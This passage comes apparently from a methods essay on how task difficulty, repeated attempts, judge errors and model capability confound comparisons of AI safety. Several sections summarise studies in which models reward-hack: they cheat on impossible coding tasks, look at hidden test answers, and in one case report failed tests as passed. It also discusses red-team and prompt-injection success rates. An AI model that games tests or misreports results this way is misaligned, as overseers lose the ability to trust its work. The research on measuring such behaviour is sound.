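The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be significant by itself. But if difficulty made no difference and each model were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all 13 going up would be about 1 in 8,000.

The exact percentages need some caution. Thaman describes ten instances of six steps for each type of job, which gives 60 observations per model for each type, so the lowest possible rate above zero should be 1.7%. Yet the paper reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 on the four types of job, and its main text does not explain how they arose.

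Taken at face value, these rates can produce the same reversal as the invented example when two models have similar rates. OpenAI's o1 hacks less often than o4-mini on both variants, but if 80% of o1's jobs were hard and only 20% of o4-mini's were, o1's overall rate would be 11.3% and o4-mini's 9.8%. The models furthest apart in the table cannot be reversed. GPT-4o would have a lower overall rate than DeepSeek-R1-Zero whatever the mix of jobs, because GPT-4o's rate on hard jobs is far below DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate on standard ones.

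Hard jobs also take longer, which gives a model more chances to find a shortcut. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls (commands or file operations) on standard jobs and 23 on hard ones. If every call carried the same risk, o1's rate would rise from 6.8% to 12.6% on hard jobs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 24.9%. Both predictions are close to the rates Thaman found, so length alone could explain the increase for these two models. Length could not explain GPT-4o's increase, since its rate would rise only from 0.9% to 1.7%. Whether or not length is the cause, a model that receives more hard jobs will have more failures per job, so difficulty can confound model comparisons.

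### Tasks with no honest solution

If difficulty encourages cheating, impossible tasks might produce the most. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, which uses bugs in real software projects, and on 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which uses short, self-contained problems.

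The gap is consistent with the idea that harder work leads to more cheating, but it doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. The SWE-bench tasks involved many files and gave the models a full set of tools, whereas the models had no tools for the LiveCodeBench tasks. Comparing models points the other way, because Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although the original versions were easier for them. This is possibly because the skills needed to solve a task also help a model get round its tests.

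Repeated failure had a modest effect. When models could resubmit their work after failing the tests, the average cheating rate on one set of tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Instructions had a much larger effect. On one set of LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On a set of SWE-bench tasks, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could stop and ask for human help. If two companies give their models different instructions, that difference could therefore distort a comparison far more than difficulty does.

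*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of data instead. Seven AI agents built statistical models to predict a value from a table of numbers. Each dataset contained an optional shortcut that improved the score on a public test but failed on hidden data. AI judges classed 57.1% of all final solutions as reward hacking. The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. More data makes the real pattern easier to learn, so this again suggests that agents cheat less when honest work is easier.

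However, the rate of reward hacking did not fall with more data in one of the three types of task. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the shortcut there remained the easiest way to get a high score even with more data. Another type contained no pattern, so an agent could not do better than chance without cheating. It had the lowest rate, 16.3%, compared with 72.5% and 82.5% for the other two.

The scoring rules partly explain that low figure. On the task without a pattern, agents often looked at the test answers, but the judges counted this only if it affected the final solution. The two judges also disagreed more on these runs than on the others, with rates of 11.7% and 21.0%. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that hopeless tasks produce the most cheating. Thaman's explanation that models hack when the shortcut is simpler than the honest solution fits more of the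 evidence.

### An internal sign that a task is going badly

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between difficulty and cheating inside three models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model wrote short stories in which an everyday task, such as tuning a piano, was going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The researchers used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of story as a "task badness" pattern.

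When a model read that its work had failed, the pattern was stronger the more failures were reported, up to about ten. Increasing another number in the same message, the seconds the test had taken, did not have the same effect. In Qwen's runs on ImpossibleBench, the pattern strengthened over the ten turns before the model first cheated, then dropped sharply. It barely changed in runs without cheating.

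The researchers then altered the pattern directly. Weakening it cut Qwen's cheating rate on one task from 97% to 39%, and strengthening it on another task raised the rate from 41% to 87%. Weakening it further stopped the cheating, but Qwen then often reported that failed tests had passed. These interventions were about ten times as large as the natural rise before Qwen cheated, so they show that the pattern can affect cheating, but they don't show how much ordinary cheating it explains.

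The results were weaker for the other two models. In Gemma, the pattern grew stronger before the model cheated on ImpossibleBench, but altering it made no difference on a second task. In GPT-OSS, the pattern was just as strong in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, though weakening it reduced cheating. The study used only one or two tasks per model, and one set of Qwen's runs included just five cases of cheating.

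If repeated failure leads to cheating, the number of failed attempts is a mediator, and an evaluator should not adjust for it. Model A may be safer than model B mainly because it solves more problems on the first try, and comparing the two only on runs with five failed attempts would hide that advantage.

### Measuring difficulty before the work starts

Experimenters can make a puzzle harder by adding discs, but an evaluator working from usage records has to estimate how hard each task was. One way is to measure how long each task takes a skilled person and count longer tasks as harder. This measure has a clear meaning and doesn't depend on the models being compared. But timing people is expensive, and tasks that take people a long time may be easy for a model. For example, a person might need a day to reformat a thousand records that a model can convert in a minute.

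A cheaper way to measure difficulty is to have someone with relevant experience read and rate each request, ideally without knowing which model handled it or how it went. Experts may disagree, though, and may overlook what makes a task hard for a model.

A third option is to run the tasks on a panel of other models and count how many fail. This measures difficulty for AI models directly, but real tasks can be hard to repeat because they involve private files or websites that change. A plain pass rate also counts a failure by the strongest model the same as a failure by the weakest.

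### Item response theory

Item response theory makes fuller use of such a panel. Examiners developed it to compare people who had answered different questions. From a table of who passed what, it estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In safety testing, the test-takers are AI models, the questions are prompts, and a pass is usually a safe response. The two-parameter version of the theory gives the probability that model *m* passes prompt *j* as

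P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ₘ − *b*ⱼ)))

- *θ*ₘ (theta) is the model's ability, which here means its tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards.
- *b*ⱼ is the prompt's difficulty. A model whose ability equals *b*ⱼ has a 50% chance of passing.
- *a*ⱼ is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises as ability increases past *b*ⱼ.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

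A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of passing a prompt with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. If the difficulty is 2, the chance falls to 27%. With a discrimination of 2, the two figures become 88% and 12%, so whether the model passes is better evidence of its ability.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this formula to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. They estimated each model's ability separately on every benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of underlying traits, or factors, that could account for the differences between models. This second step used the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks that shaped them:

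- **Refusal strictness** is the tendency to refuse. Models that score high on it turn down more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that merely look harmful.
- **Truthfulness** has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).
- **Contextual harm** draws on one benchmark of harmful requests and one of health questions. It has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

If models have no single safety ability, prompts have no single level of safety difficulty either. For example, a harmless question about poisons is hard for a model that refuses too much but easy for one that refuses too little.

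Even a single benchmark can measure several abilities. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the results of 81 models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Their predictions improved when they estimated three refusal abilities for each model instead of one: for direct requests, for requests inside a longer scenario, and for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When they compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall tendency to refuse, one company's models still passed more often on a handful of prompts. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched the models on the ability relevant to each prompt. An overall difficulty score can therefore be misleading when two models have different strengths.

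The estimates for individual prompts are also unstable. Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, while the largest of these AI studies had 192. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves and picked the 25 AdvBench prompts with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those prompts kept only 28% of that discrimination on average. The figure rose to 68% when they added statistical constraints that limit extreme estimates.

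Despite these problems, the theory can correct for large differences in the difficulty of the prompts that models receive. An adaptive test chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier answers, so safer models tend to get harder prompts. Their raw pass rates may then look no better than other models', much as A's hard tasks hurt its record. The formula can correct for this because the researchers had already estimated each prompt's difficulty using other models. With about ten prompts chosen this way, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could rank models on some benchmarks in almost the same order as with the full set.

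### Hard to do or hard to do safely

In these studies, *b* measures how hard it is to respond safely, not how hard it is to do the task. Writing an insulting message is easy, but refusing to write one may be hard for a model when the request is embedded in a long, sympathetic story. There is little risk of cheating on a theorem proof if no shortcut exists, even when the proof is very hard.

In Hack-Verifiable TextArena, Roth and colleagues separately varied how hard the game was and how hard the shortcut was to find. Reward hacking increased in most cases when the game was harder, and fell when the game stayed the same but the shortcut was harder to find. Two models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, took the shortcut every time the instructions pointed it out and never otherwise.

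An evaluator may therefore need to label each task with both how hard it is to complete honestly and how easy it is to complete unsafely. A company's router probably assigns tasks mostly by the first, since it sends work to a model that can do it. But if difficult jobs also tend to come with more access to files and passwords, they offer more ways to do harm, and adjusting for difficulty alone would leave some confounding.

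How often an agent cheats also depends on the kind of task. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tempted nine agents to cheat in ten areas and found overall cheating rates from 11% to 78%. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 100% of office assignments but 2% of board games, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 55% of office assignments and 100% of board games. Which of the two looks safer therefore depends on the task, and no single ranking of tasks from easy to hard fits both agents' results. Phan and colleagues list difficulty among the factors that still need study, so it is unclear how much of this variation difficulty explains.

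Average scores can also hide differences in performance across levels of difficulty. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five versions of a language model on mathematics problems, with each version trained on a different level of difficulty. The versions had almost identical average scores, although those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. The experiment measured mathematical skill, but average safety scores could hide differences in the same way.

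### Difficulty inferred from the models' own failures

Usage records rarely include difficulty labels, but inferring difficulty from how the compared models performed makes the comparison circular. Suppose two models each do 1,000 equally difficult tasks, and the first fails on 100 while the second fails on 20. If an evaluator labels a task "hard" whenever the model that did it failed, the first model has 100 hard tasks and the second has 20. Both fail on every hard task and no easy one, so they look equally safe at each level of difficulty. The first model's failure rate is five times as high, but the labels make this look like the result of harder tasks.

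No careful evaluator would use such a crude rule, but labels based on retries or time spent have a milder form of the same problem.

Item response theory alone does not solve this. Its formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If A and B have done no tasks in common, an analyst can add 1 to B's ability and 1 to the difficulty of all B's tasks without changing any predicted result. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the data whether B is a safe model with hard tasks or a less safe model with easy ones. Software may still produce a ranking because it usually assumes a distribution of abilities, but the ranking then depends on that assumption.

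The studies of safety benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because the models answered the same prompts. For usage records, an evaluator could run a sample of both models' tasks on several other models, estimate difficulty from those results, and keep the estimates fixed when comparing A with B. The other models should come from several developers, since models from one company may share weaknesses. The estimates will go out of date. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn in a blog post about their study that future models will need a new calibration.

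### When one label in five is wrong

Even independent labels contain mistakes. Suppose an expert labels the 2,000 tasks in the example of A and B without knowing the outcomes, but calls 20% of the easy tasks hard and 20% of the hard tasks easy. A did 200 easy tasks and 800 hard ones. Its "easy" group now contains 160 tasks that really are easy and 160 that are hard. At A's true failure rates of 1% and 10%, the group has 1.6 + 16 = 17.6 expected failures in 320 tasks, or 5.5%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table:

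| | Labelled easy | Labelled hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 17.6 failures in 320 (5.5%) | 64.4 failures in 680 (9.5%) |
| Model B | 18.8 failures in 680 (2.8%) | 27.2 failures in 320 (8.5%) |

A is safer than B on both kinds of task, yet it looks worse in both columns. The errors affect the models unequally because they did different work. Half of A's "easy" tasks are really hard, compared with about 6% of B's. Half of B's "hard" tasks are really easy, compared with about 6% of A's.

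Standardising to an even mix of labels gives A a failure rate of 7.5% and B a rate of 5.6%. With correct labels, the rates would be 5.5% and 8.5%. The adjustment reduces the crude gap against A from 3.6 points to 1.9, but the true gap is 3.0 points in A's favour, so only about a quarter of the bias has been removed. An evaluator who saw A do worse at both difficulty levels might well conclude that difficulty did not contribute to the gap.

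Much smaller errors can also mislead. A starts to look worse on "easy" tasks once 3.4% of the labels are wrong. At just under 10%, it also looks worse after standardisation, and at 15% it looks worse on "hard" tasks. These thresholds apply only to this example, where the two models had very different work. The same errors would distort the comparison less if the work were more similar.

An evaluator who knows the error rate can undo its effect. One way to estimate it is to have several experts relabel a random sample of tasks with more care. If 20% of labels are wrong in each direction, the true number of hard tasks that A did is

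(0.8 × 680 − 0.2 × 320) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 800

Applying the same formula to A's failures gives (0.8 × 64.4 − 0.2 × 17.6) ÷ 0.6 = 80, which restores its true failure rate of 10% on hard tasks. The correction makes the result less precise, and it is impossible when half the labels are wrong, because the divisor is then zero. It also assumes that labelling mistakes are equally common for both models and for successes and failures. Experts who know which tasks went wrong may be more likely to call those tasks hard, so the evaluator should hide the outcomes from them.

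## Benchmarks and red-team tests: what identical prompts do not fix

The main advantage of a benchmark over usage records is that every model gets the same prompts. Testers don't need to label how difficult each prompt is, because difficulty no longer influences which model gets which work. But a safety score also depends on how many attempts the testers made, what settings they used, who judged the answers and which answers they counted. If any of these differ between models, the comparison can be misleading even when the prompts are identical.

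### How differences return

Tables assembled from separate reports are especially likely to make differences in testing look like differences between models. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a researcher's post, describes an exercise in late 2024 in which government testing bodies from the United States, Britain and Singapore gave the same maths benchmark to the same model and each got a different result. They traced the discrepancy to how their software read the answers and the answer length it allowed. If each body had tested a different model, readers would probably have attributed the discrepancy to the models.

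Faulty test software can produce much larger errors. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with a reported attack success rate of 62.8%. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that a human or automated judge counts as having drawn unwanted behaviour from the model. With corrected software, the rate fell to 0%. The old figure came largely from attacks that never reached the model and from flawed scoring.

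Using the same settings for every model removes this kind of error, but the choice of settings still matters. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* measured how often six models avoided sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When the models answered directly, Claude Opus avoided it in 49.0% of cases and Llama 4 in 11.0%. When a program split each task into pieces and combined the results, the figures were 32.2% and 29.8%. The gap shrank from 38 points to 2.4, even though both models had the same prompts and settings in each comparison.

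In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to draw unwanted behaviour from a model, and their effort can differ between models. They may well try harder against a stronger model, because its release matters more or because it resists their early attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success against a strong model and a 5% chance against a weak one, and attempts are independent. If the testers make 100 attempts on the strong model and 10 on the weak one, they have a 63% chance of breaking the strong model and a 40% chance of breaking the weak one. The safer model is more likely to end up with the worse record because testers attacked it more often, much as Model A had the worse record because it faced harder tasks.

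Another difference arises when evaluators calculate a harm rate only over the prompts that a model agreed to act on. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, gives a conditional harm rate of 100% for Mistral-7B, but this covers only the 23 harmful requests on which the model made a tool call. Suppose a cautious model answers 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts and gives real help in 50 of those answers, while a permissive one answers 800 and gives real help in 160. The cautious model's harm rate is higher among answered prompts (50% against 20%) but lower among all prompts (5% against 16%). The conditional rate leaves out the cautious model's refusals, which are the main reason it is safer.

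### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often draw conclusions from attack success rates that are not comparable. The paper treats each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability (the estimand). The definition of that probability has to state what counts as a success, which harmful goals attackers have and how common each one is (the goal distribution), and the attack conditions, such as the number of attempts.

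Two rates can support a conclusion about safety if they meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A medical researcher would not compare the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment with the share alive three years after the old one, however large the samples. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures the probability it is meant to estimate.

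The usual name hides a common breach of coherence. An "attack success rate" is generally the share of goals that attackers achieved, not the share of attempts that worked, so allowing more attempts per goal raises it. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

In a study by Huang and colleagues, one attack method succeeded on 89% of goals and another on 31% against the same model. But the first method had 392 responses per goal to choose from, and the second had one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that these figures do not show which method works better.

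Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone could achieve. An earlier study had compared 17 attack methods, each allowed about 50 attempts per goal, with a baseline of harmful prompts sent once, unaltered. For Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in that study, the baseline success rate was 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered prompts to that model 50 times each, using a setting that makes its answers more varied, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent advantage over the baseline may have come from the extra attempts.

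The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking of models. In an experiment with 100 prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that more random settings barely changed the average chance of success on a single attempt, which stayed around 20% except at the most extreme settings. But that chance was spread more evenly across prompts, so the success rate over 49 attempts rose. For example, suppose an invented model F always complies with 20% of harmful prompts and never with the rest, while an invented model G has a 5% chance of complying with any prompt on each attempt. After one attempt per prompt, F's rate is 20% and G's is 5%. After 50 attempts, F's is still 20%, while G's is 92%. Both rankings are correct, but the first is relevant to a casual user and the second to a persistent attacker, so a report has to state how many attempts it used.

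The goal distribution plays the same part as the standard mix in direct standardisation. Most benchmarks give every prompt equal weight. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting each category of harm by how often such requests occur in real use. The mix of attack types also matters. In tests of web agents for *ANGLER* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with planted web content in at most 5.4% of cases for four types of attack, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%. With another type, attackers reached their goal in 32.5% of cases against GPT-6.1 Sol and 32.9% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. An average over all types would therefore depend heavily on how many attacks of each type the benchmark contained.

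Some prompts do not belong in the test. The 160 prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in the "political activities" category. They judged seven others borderline and two harmless. Giving a useful answer to such prompts raises a model's attack success rate.

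### Judges that make different mistakes about different models

Most large tests use another AI model to judge the answers. If the judge's error rates differ between the models under test, equally safe models will get different scores. The expected score is

measured rate = (true rate × share of real successes the judge catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers it wrongly flags)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attackers truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both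 systems.

Judges have disagreed enough to reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which, according to a rule-based judge, the same attack succeeded against Claude Haiku in 24% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 40%. According to a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%.

An evaluator can correct for these errors in much the same way as for wrong difficulty labels. People check a sample of each model's answers to estimate how often the judge wrongly flags harmless answers (its false positive rate) and how often it catches real successes (its true positive rate). The evaluator then subtracts the false positive rate from the measured rate and divides the result by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 for one system and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 for the other, or 50%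 for both. The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model, because a single pooled estimate would leave the bias in place.

### What a red-team result can prove

Even a fair test may be too small to reveal much about rare harms, which may be the most serious. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a result should change anyone's belief about a model. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench. If its true harm rate were 1%, this would happen only 0.5% of the time, so the result is good evidence against a rate that high. But it would happen 59% of the time at a true rate of 0.1%, and 95% of the time at 0.01%, so it is much weaker evidence against rates that low.

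Comparing two models takes more prompts than checking one. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only 23%. Kaur's calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. Testers who give both models the same prompts can compare them prompt by prompt, which should require fewer prompts if the same ones tend to produce harmful responses from both. But many benchmark prompts are variations on a template, so they carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, they are worth about 150 independent ones.

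Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence, but how strong depends on the gap between their success rates against unsafe and safe models. Suppose a red team breaks unsafe models in 90% of its campaigns and safe ones in 10%. If a campaign against a new model fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. Now suppose the team still breaks unsafe models in 90% of campaigns but breaks safe ones in 85%. A failed campaign then raises the odds that the model is safe by only 50%, and a successful one raises the odds that it is unsafe by just 6%.

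Kaur therefore asks for a positive control, a reference model that testers know can do the harmful task. If the red team cannot get the behaviour from that model, failing to get it from a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur also counts a whole campaign as one trial, because when an expert sends a hundred prompts and adjusts each one based on the last answer, the prompts are not independent tests.

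Identical prompts do not make a test resemble real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what real attackers send. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaur's precise figures depend on assumed harm rates, but the main point about rare harms holds for any plausible rates.

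### Inability mistaken for safety

An agent causes harm in a test only if it attempts the harmful task and then manages to complete it:

rate of completed harm = share of harmful tasks attempted × share of attempts completed

In the earlier example of two web agents under attack, the weak agent was hijacked 60% of the time but completed only 5% of the hijacked tasks, so its attack success rate was 3%. The strong agent was hijacked 20% of the time and completed 75% of those tasks, for a rate of 15%. If the weak agent's developer improves its general skills until it also completes 75% of the tasks it starts, and it remains just as easy to hijack, its rate rises from 3% to 45%. Its original rate was low because it lacked skills that the developer would want to improve anyway.

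Several recent studies have found that models can score low on harm because they are unable to complete the task. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined answers in different languages that a judge had labelled as not harmful. These included refusals, but also misunderstandings and unusable text. Lower observed harm came with more failed answers, which rose from 8.2% to 22.0% of responses, while refusals stayed near 25%. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) compared three coding agents and found that when an attack failed, it was usually because of an execution error of a kind that also disrupted legitimate work. In *ANGLER*, agents engaged with two types of planted content in about half of cases, but the attackers reached their goal in fewer than one in five.

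The simplest way to separate willingness from ability is to report them as two numbers. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, scores how much of the harmful task the agent completed and separately records whether it refused at any point. An agent that completes little of the harm and rarely refuses probably lacks skill. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) also reports both a refusal rate and the proportion of a task's harmful steps that the agent carried out.

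Other studies sort outcomes into categories. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, distinguishes "Safe Refusal" from "Incapable", which made up 12.5% of results. "Incapable" includes agents that abandoned the task and agents that refused when there was a clear and safe way to finish it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can object to a request as harmful and also state that it lacks the means to carry it out, so the boundary between refusal and inability is not always clear. A model that doesn't object is also not necessarily willing to comply.

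Harmless tasks that need the same skills help check whether a model scored low because it was unable to carry out the attack. In the corrected test of Llama 3.1 8B, the model read the planted instructions in 41 of 43 attacks and completed its legitimate task 72% of the time, but never followed the planted instructions. Inability is therefore a poor explanation for its score of 0%, but it remains possible because following those instructions might have required skills that the legitimate tasks did not.

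Models can also cause harm because they fail to recognise it. *ManagerBench* (2025) tested whether this explained why some models chose harmful actions to meet a business goal. The models' ratings of how harmful the options were came close to people's, so they could evidently tell which option was harmful and chose it anyway. Better understanding alone would probably not have made them safer.

A model's inability to help with a harmful task protects against misuse while it lasts. Yu and colleagues observe that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, because it could help with weapons design that GPT-2 cannot manage. The rate of completed harm is enough to judge whether a model can help a terrorist today, but judging whether it can be trusted with more tools, or predicting how its successor will behave, requires knowing the two parts of that rate separately.

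### Capability as a common cause

The same problem affects studies that compare dozens of models to learn whether a safety benchmark predicts failures in use. A model's general capability can influence both its safety score and how often it fails. Four invented models illustrate this. Two are built on a weak base model and two on a strong one, where a base model is the general model that developers then train for particular behaviour. Measured risk is the share of harmful test tasks a model completes, and the failure rate is the share of ordinary tasks in which it does damage.

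| | Measured risk | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak base, no safety training | 6% | 12% |
| Weak base, safety training | 3% | 10% |
| Strong base, no safety training | 30% | 5% |
| Strong base, safety training | 10% | 3% |

Safety training lowers both the measured risk and the failure rate of each base model. But the two weak models have a lower average measured risk than the two strong ones (4.5% versus 20%) and a higher average failure rate (11% versus 4%).

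Across all four, lower measured risk goes with a higher failure rate (a correlation of −0.56). Inability is the confounder here, because it makes a model look harmless on the test and also makes it fail more often in use.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track capability. They took the scores of 24 base models and 22 chat models on ordinary benchmarks, such as maths and general knowledge, and combined them into a capability score, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. This score explained just over 70% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. They then correlated the capability score with each safety benchmark. The table gives the results for chat models, and a positive number means that more capable models scored as safer.

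| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 0.80 |
| CyberSecEval 2 (MITRE) | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 0.55 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Refusing harmful requests | −0.37 to 0.24, by category |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with users | −0.73 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.86 to −0.87 |

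Among base models, which have had no training to refuse, the HarmBench correlations ranged from −0.41 to −0.54, so more capable models tended to comply more with harmful requests. Training weakened that link, though with only 22 chat models, the smaller correlations are compatible with zero. Ren and colleagues also accept that the results depend on the models and benchmarks chosen, and that a benchmark closely tied to capability can still be worth running. They worry that a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

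*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, examines individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. It analyzes 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, using a version of item response theory that allows for several abilities. Without information about each benchmark's purpose, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. Several tests of harmful requests, including HarmBench, correlated strongly with the safety dimension (0.84 to 0.91 in absolute value) and much less with reasoning, so willingness to refuse is not just a matter of capability.

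BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. BBQ's multiple-choice format may partly explain this. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, five models gave safe answers to 83% of BBQ's questions in multiple-choice form and 99.2% in open-ended form, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 8.4 points to under 2.5. WMDP scores fell as reasoning improved, as they did in *Safetywashing*. Ai2 warns that all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier and that other benchmarks might produce different dimensions.

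### Preparation for the test and shared base models

Developers also prepare models for the kinds of question that benchmarks contain. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models on two capability benchmarks. At equal computing power, models trained after November 2023 led older ones by 7 percentage points on general knowledge and 19 on maths. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, and both leads shrank to about half a point. They also recreated the leads by giving the extra training to only some of the older models.

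This remedy works less well for safety tests. Extra training in refusal would change the behaviour that the test is meant to measure, and the model that users get won't have had that training. Testing on kinds of prompt that no developer has prepared for seems better.

Models built on the same base model also share strengths and weaknesses. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, treat the base model as a common confounder in the scores of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. A good base model can raise several scores at once, which may look as if one skill produced another. After controlling for the base model, they found a causal chain from general problem-solving to instruction-following to mathematical reasoning. The study did not cover safety, but the same reasoning applies because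 two chat models with different base models differ in much more than their safety training.

### Should a comparison adjust for capability?

A company choosing a model should compare failure rates on its own mix of work without adjusting for capability, because capability is part of what it is choosing. A model that understands which files matter is less likely to delete them. Adjusting for capability would remove that benefit from the comparison, just as adjusting for administrator rights would hide a harmful habit. In the table of four models, the company would pick the strong model with safety training, which fails on 3% of tasks.

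When the goal is to judge a training method, though, capability is a confounder, because a better base model could be mistaken for the method's effect or hide it. Adjusting for a capability score is a crude remedy. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) shows that such scores are often proxies for model size, and proposes a statistical model that separates size from capability. The models being compared may also not overlap in capability, since no small model matches the largest ones. Safety training can itself lower a capability score, for example by removing dangerous knowledge, which makes capability partly a mediator.

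Comparing versions of the same base model with and without safety training avoids most of these problems. In the invented example, the training halves the weak model's measured risk and cuts the strong model's by two thirds. A regulator worried mainly about misuse might still prefer the weak model with safety training, whose measured risk is only 3%, but should expect much of that protection to disappear when the developer moves to a stronger base model.

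## Usage logs: harder work goes to stronger models

People at work choose a model to suit the job, whereas testers can give every model the same prompts. The most detailed public evidence of how people choose comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its Claude models. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from one week in February. Claude matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, and the researchers looked up the average hourly wage of people who do that task.

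Users could choose from three classes of model: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the most capable. On paid chat accounts, they picked Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. The gap was wider between individual occupations, where users picked Opus for 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors'. These lower figures probably include free accounts, so some of that gap may reflect who pays for a subscription.

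For every extra $10 in the hourly wage of the job a task came from, Opus's share of tasks rose by 1.5 percentage points in the chat product and 2.8 points in the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. In chat, a task from a $90-an-hour job was therefore about 7.5 points more likely to go to Opus than one from a $40-an-hour job. The difference was about 14 points in the API.

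The difference between products is much larger. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Opus accounted for 54% of sessions in Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software for the user, but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork (a related product for longer tasks).

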